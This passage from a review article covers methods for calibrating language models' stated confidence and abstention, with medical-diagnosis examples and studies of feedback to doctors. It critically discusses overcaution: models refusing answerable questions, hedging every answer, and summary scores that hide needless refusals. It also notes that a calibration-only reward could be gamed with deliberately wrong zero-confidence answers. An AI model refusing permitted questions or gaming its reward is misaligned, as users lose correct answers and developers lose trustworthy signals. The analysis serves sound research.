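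Neither correction improved discrimination much. Across six sets of questions and two models, the AUROC never rose above about 0.70. The PPO-C formula may be part of the reason. For any given answer, the reward changes linearly with confidence, so the rating that earns the most reward is always 0 or 1.

Both methods work without a known correct answer, so developers could use them on open-ended questions. They also had little effect on the quality of ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10, Llama-3-8B got 8.00 with ordinary training, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

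### Rewarding an accurate confidence score

When a program can check the answer, the reward can depend directly on whether the stated confidence was justified. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and rewarded it like this:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is:

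*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is never negative, so the reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more, with an 80% chance earning 0.64.

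The reward needs to include both correctness and calibration. If the model were rewarded only for calibration, it could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other penalties that favour honest confidence would not work in place of the squared penalty. Under a logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

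Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including maths, science and trivia.

| | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
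| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone made calibration worse on the unfamiliar questions, as the scoring account predicts. The new reward lowered accuracy by about one point on familiar questions and did not lower it on unfamiliar ones. Still, an error of 0.21 means that confidence on unfamiliar questions differed from accuracy by an average of 21 points, and questions about a new patient may be more like the unfamiliar questions than the familiar ones.

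Asking the model to think more carefully helped much less than changing the reward. When the researchers told the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before rating its confidence, its error on familiar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

### Why models keep stating high confidence

A good reward can fail if the model rarely states low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models, before any calibration training, stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Even most of their wrong answers came with high confidence.

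This kind of training can only reinforce what the model already does. If a model states 30% confidence once in a thousand attempts, training rarely gets a chance to reward it for doing so. Training Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward lowered its calibration error but didn't improve its discrimination, because the model mostly stated one of a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

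CalibSFT first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. To build these examples, it samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one. It then selects equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence from all the selected responses, but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

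When CalibSFT preceded training with Damani's reward, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight sets of maths questions and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight unfamiliar sets. AUROC also rose, from 0.82 to 0.86 on maths and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the others. A model's initial habit of stating high confidence can remain after training with a reward designed to remove it, whether the habit came from text, ratings or earlier scoring.

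### Training a model to stop

A calibrated model still has to decide whether to answer. The simplest way to teach this is to give one point for success, zero for an error, and *c* points (between zero and one) for a safe alternative such as "I don't know". The model should then answer only when its chance of success is above *c*.

In practice, this reward often fails. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested it on a small program that had to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square. The program almost stopped retreating when *c* was 0.1, and soon retreated every time when *c* was 0.3 or higher. Bottman and Oblomkov's maths model failed in the same two ways, answering everything under one penalty and almost nothing under another.

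Arora and colleagues explain why a model can get stuck like this. Once it nearly always retreats, it has hardly any successes to learn from, and the training signal fades. Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a model that always gives up remains under strong pressure to try again.

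In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with instructions that ranged from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult American maths contest, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model's written reasoning also changed. It wrote that it wasn't confident and then answered "I don't know", whereas an ordinarily trained model wrote that it would guess.

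Rewarding caution can make a model more successful. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a reward for stopping safely raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. The researchers suspect that the model learned to keep the board in safer states that made the game easier to finish. They didn't test long tasks such as writing software.

### Training with missing evidence

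Doctors can often order another test instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they had enough evidence to get the diagnosis right. They split each patient's record into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests, and made several versions with different parts missing. A model answered each version ten times. The researchers then trained the model to give "answer now", rather than "seek more information", a probability matching its success rate on that version.

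One patient was a two-day-old boy with green vomit and a swollen abdomen who had not passed any stool. He had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray can show a blockage, but only a biopsy confirms the cause.

| Evidence | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
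| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The trained model was still too confident when given only the history, but its confidence rose sharply when it was given the decisive result. Adding evidence is a better test of how well a model estimates its own uncertainty than Tahermazandarani's test, which added warnings but left the evidence unchanged.

Across four models and three sets of questions, the training reduced the Brier score (the average squared error of the confidence estimates) by 20% to 60%. A version trained only on complete records did worse on every measure. That fits Braitsch and colleagues' suggestion that complete case descriptions teach models to stop asking too soon. But Li and colleagues prepared the missing evidence in advance, so the models didn't have to question a patient or choose a test.

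*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to questions about medical images. A model saw each question with either its image or a black rectangle, and with the wrong answer options either kept or replaced. It learned to change its confidence between these versions by as much as its accuracy changed. For MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, average calibration error over three benchmarks fell from 0.416 to 0.155.

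The results behind this average varied widely by benchmark. On the easiest, which also supplied the training questions, calibration error worsened from 0.146 to 0.184, but AUROC improved from 0.63 to 0.93. On the hardest, the model learned to be less confident, which cut calibration error from 0.656 to 0.184, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.51).

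### Rescaling and confidence thresholds

Rescaling takes much less computation because it adjusts the confidence scores of a finished model. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw answer scores by a single number, the temperature, which is fitted on questions with known answers. Kumaran's team also applied this method to GPT-4o.

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested temperature scaling on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B. Qwen answered 56.1% of the English questions correctly, but its average confidence was 94.8%. A temperature of about 8.7 reduced its calibration error from 0.388 to 0.068. Across both models and languages, temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the error.

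On the Arabic questions, Jais's error fell from 0.308 to 0.042, but the improvement was almost useless because the model now gave nearly every answer a confidence of around 30%, which was also its accuracy. Temperature scaling can't change which option a model picks or supply information that the scores lack. Li and colleagues also tested Platt scaling, which stretches or shifts all confidence scores by the same formula. It made the scores more accurate on average but left their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

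Rescaling also doesn't change the model's wording. A chatbot with a corrected confidence of 55% could still write "This is a heart attack" unless its developers show users the number or make the model use it.

A model can be made to abstain when its confidence falls below a set threshold. When Mariya had Qwen answer only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. This method relies on correct answers getting higher confidence scores than wrong ones, so it would help much less with a model like Jais, and wrong answers given with high confidence will still get through.

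A model can also list several possible answers. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to find a probability cutoff, then includes every option above it, so that the list contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. Mariya's lists contained the right answer about as often as intended, but Qwen's averaged 2.5 of the four English options, and a quarter of them included all four. The 90% guarantee holds only on average, not for each patient, and only for questions like those used to set the cutoff.

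### What has been tried with doctors

Nobody can rescale a doctor, but feedback on outcomes is a rough equivalent of training on checked answers.

Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 69 Dutch trainees in general practice to diagnose 12 written cases with or without seeing the correct diagnosis after each one. Both groups were right about 42% of the time. This feedback didn't significantly change either overconfidence or the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

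Seeing their mistakes seems to have made the trainees less confident in general, but mostly on the cases they got right, which is discouraging. Without feedback, their confidence averaged 6.49 out of 9 on correct diagnoses and 5.30 on wrong ones, a difference of 1.19 points. With feedback, the averages were 5.90 and 5.11, a difference of 0.79. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

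The same kind of feedback had improved calibration on easy cases in an earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that participants who were nearly always right could have improved simply by giving every case a high rating.

*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and then another 10 without feedback. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those told whether they had been right, and 19% among those also told why a diagnosis was correct. Explanations may therefore help more than right-or-wrong feedback alone. But the interns' diagnoses improved too, so it isn't clear that they became better at judging their own accuracy. The test also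 came immediately after the training, so the study doesn't show whether any benefit lasts.

In structured reflection, doctors set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses before choosing one. This may improve their calibration, as considering alternatives did for GPT-4 in Tian's experiments. Kuhn and colleagues suggest giving doctors feedback on their reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, to help them notice signs that they are struggling with a case.

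Courses on uncertainty need a clear aim, because they can teach doctors to hedge less as well as more. Training radiologists to sound more confident will help patients only if the radiologists' hedges were unnecessary. The organisers of either kind of course would need to check how often doctors' doubts turn out to be justified.

### The cost of too much doubt

Every method that makes a model abstain also stops it from giving some correct answers. The results from Mariya and from Arora and colleagues show how much this loss can vary. The table gives outcomes per 100 questions. The AIME figures for correct answers are upper limits because they assume that the model never abstained under the boldest instruction.

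| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English medical questions, answering all | 56.1 | 43.9 | 0 |
| The same model, answering the surest 20% | 18.0 | 2.0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-4B on AIME, boldest instruction | 20.9 | 79.1 | 0 |
| The same model, most cautious instruction | 17.8 | 8.9 | 73.3 |

The threshold on medical questions avoided about 42 errors but lost 38 correct answers, or 1.1 errors avoided for each correct answer lost. Random refusals would have avoided 0.8. On AIME, the trained model avoided about 23 errors for each correct answer lost, compared with about 4 for random refusals. The tasks and models are too different to tell how much of the trained model's advantage came from its training. Comparison with random refusals is a useful check on any claim that abstaining has made a model safer.

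Common summary scores can hide needless refusals. Arora and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench and reported an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions it declined. The score rose from 0.472 with a bolder instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary assistant of the same size. However, a model that refused every question would score 0.67 on a test where half the questions were unanswerable, so readers also need to know how many answerable questions the model declined.

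Hedging every answer in words is like Jais's constant 30%. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges all of them. It has warned users about all 20 errors, but 80 of its 100 warnings were unnecessary. Researchers can detect this by comparing how often a model hedges its right and wrong answers. If the rates are the same, the hedges don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

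A model can also learn to hedge as a matter of style. The essays in Bakhshi's study contained many hesitant phrases with no stated grounds for doubt, and training on ratings that reward cautious language would probably produce more of them. The rewards used by Damani and by Leng avoid this problem because they apply to a numerical confidence score, but they don't teach the model to match its wording to that score. A developer could convert each hedge to a probability and score it the same way, but would first have to account for Liu and Cohan's finding that the same hedge reflects different levels of confidence on different questions.

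### What developers ask of their models

In their published guidelines, developers ask models to be both candid and useful. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, lists calibration among the constitution's honesty requirements.

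According to a summary of the constitution, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic considers the risk of Claude being unhelpful or overcautious just as real as the risk of it being harmful or dishonest. The summary also says Claude should avoid "epistemic cowardice", or being deliberately vague to avoid taking a position. By these standards, a model that hedged every answer would be neither calibrated nor helpful.

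OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, along with avoiding errors and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises. An October revision made honesty and transparency one of five core values and removed most of the detailed style guidance (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

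Such guidelines affect users only if models follow them. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of tests for this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes them as a way to measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, including its defaults on honesty and factuality. To test calibration properly, such an evaluation would have to include questions the model can answer as well as questions it can't, because otherwise a model could pass by doubting everything.
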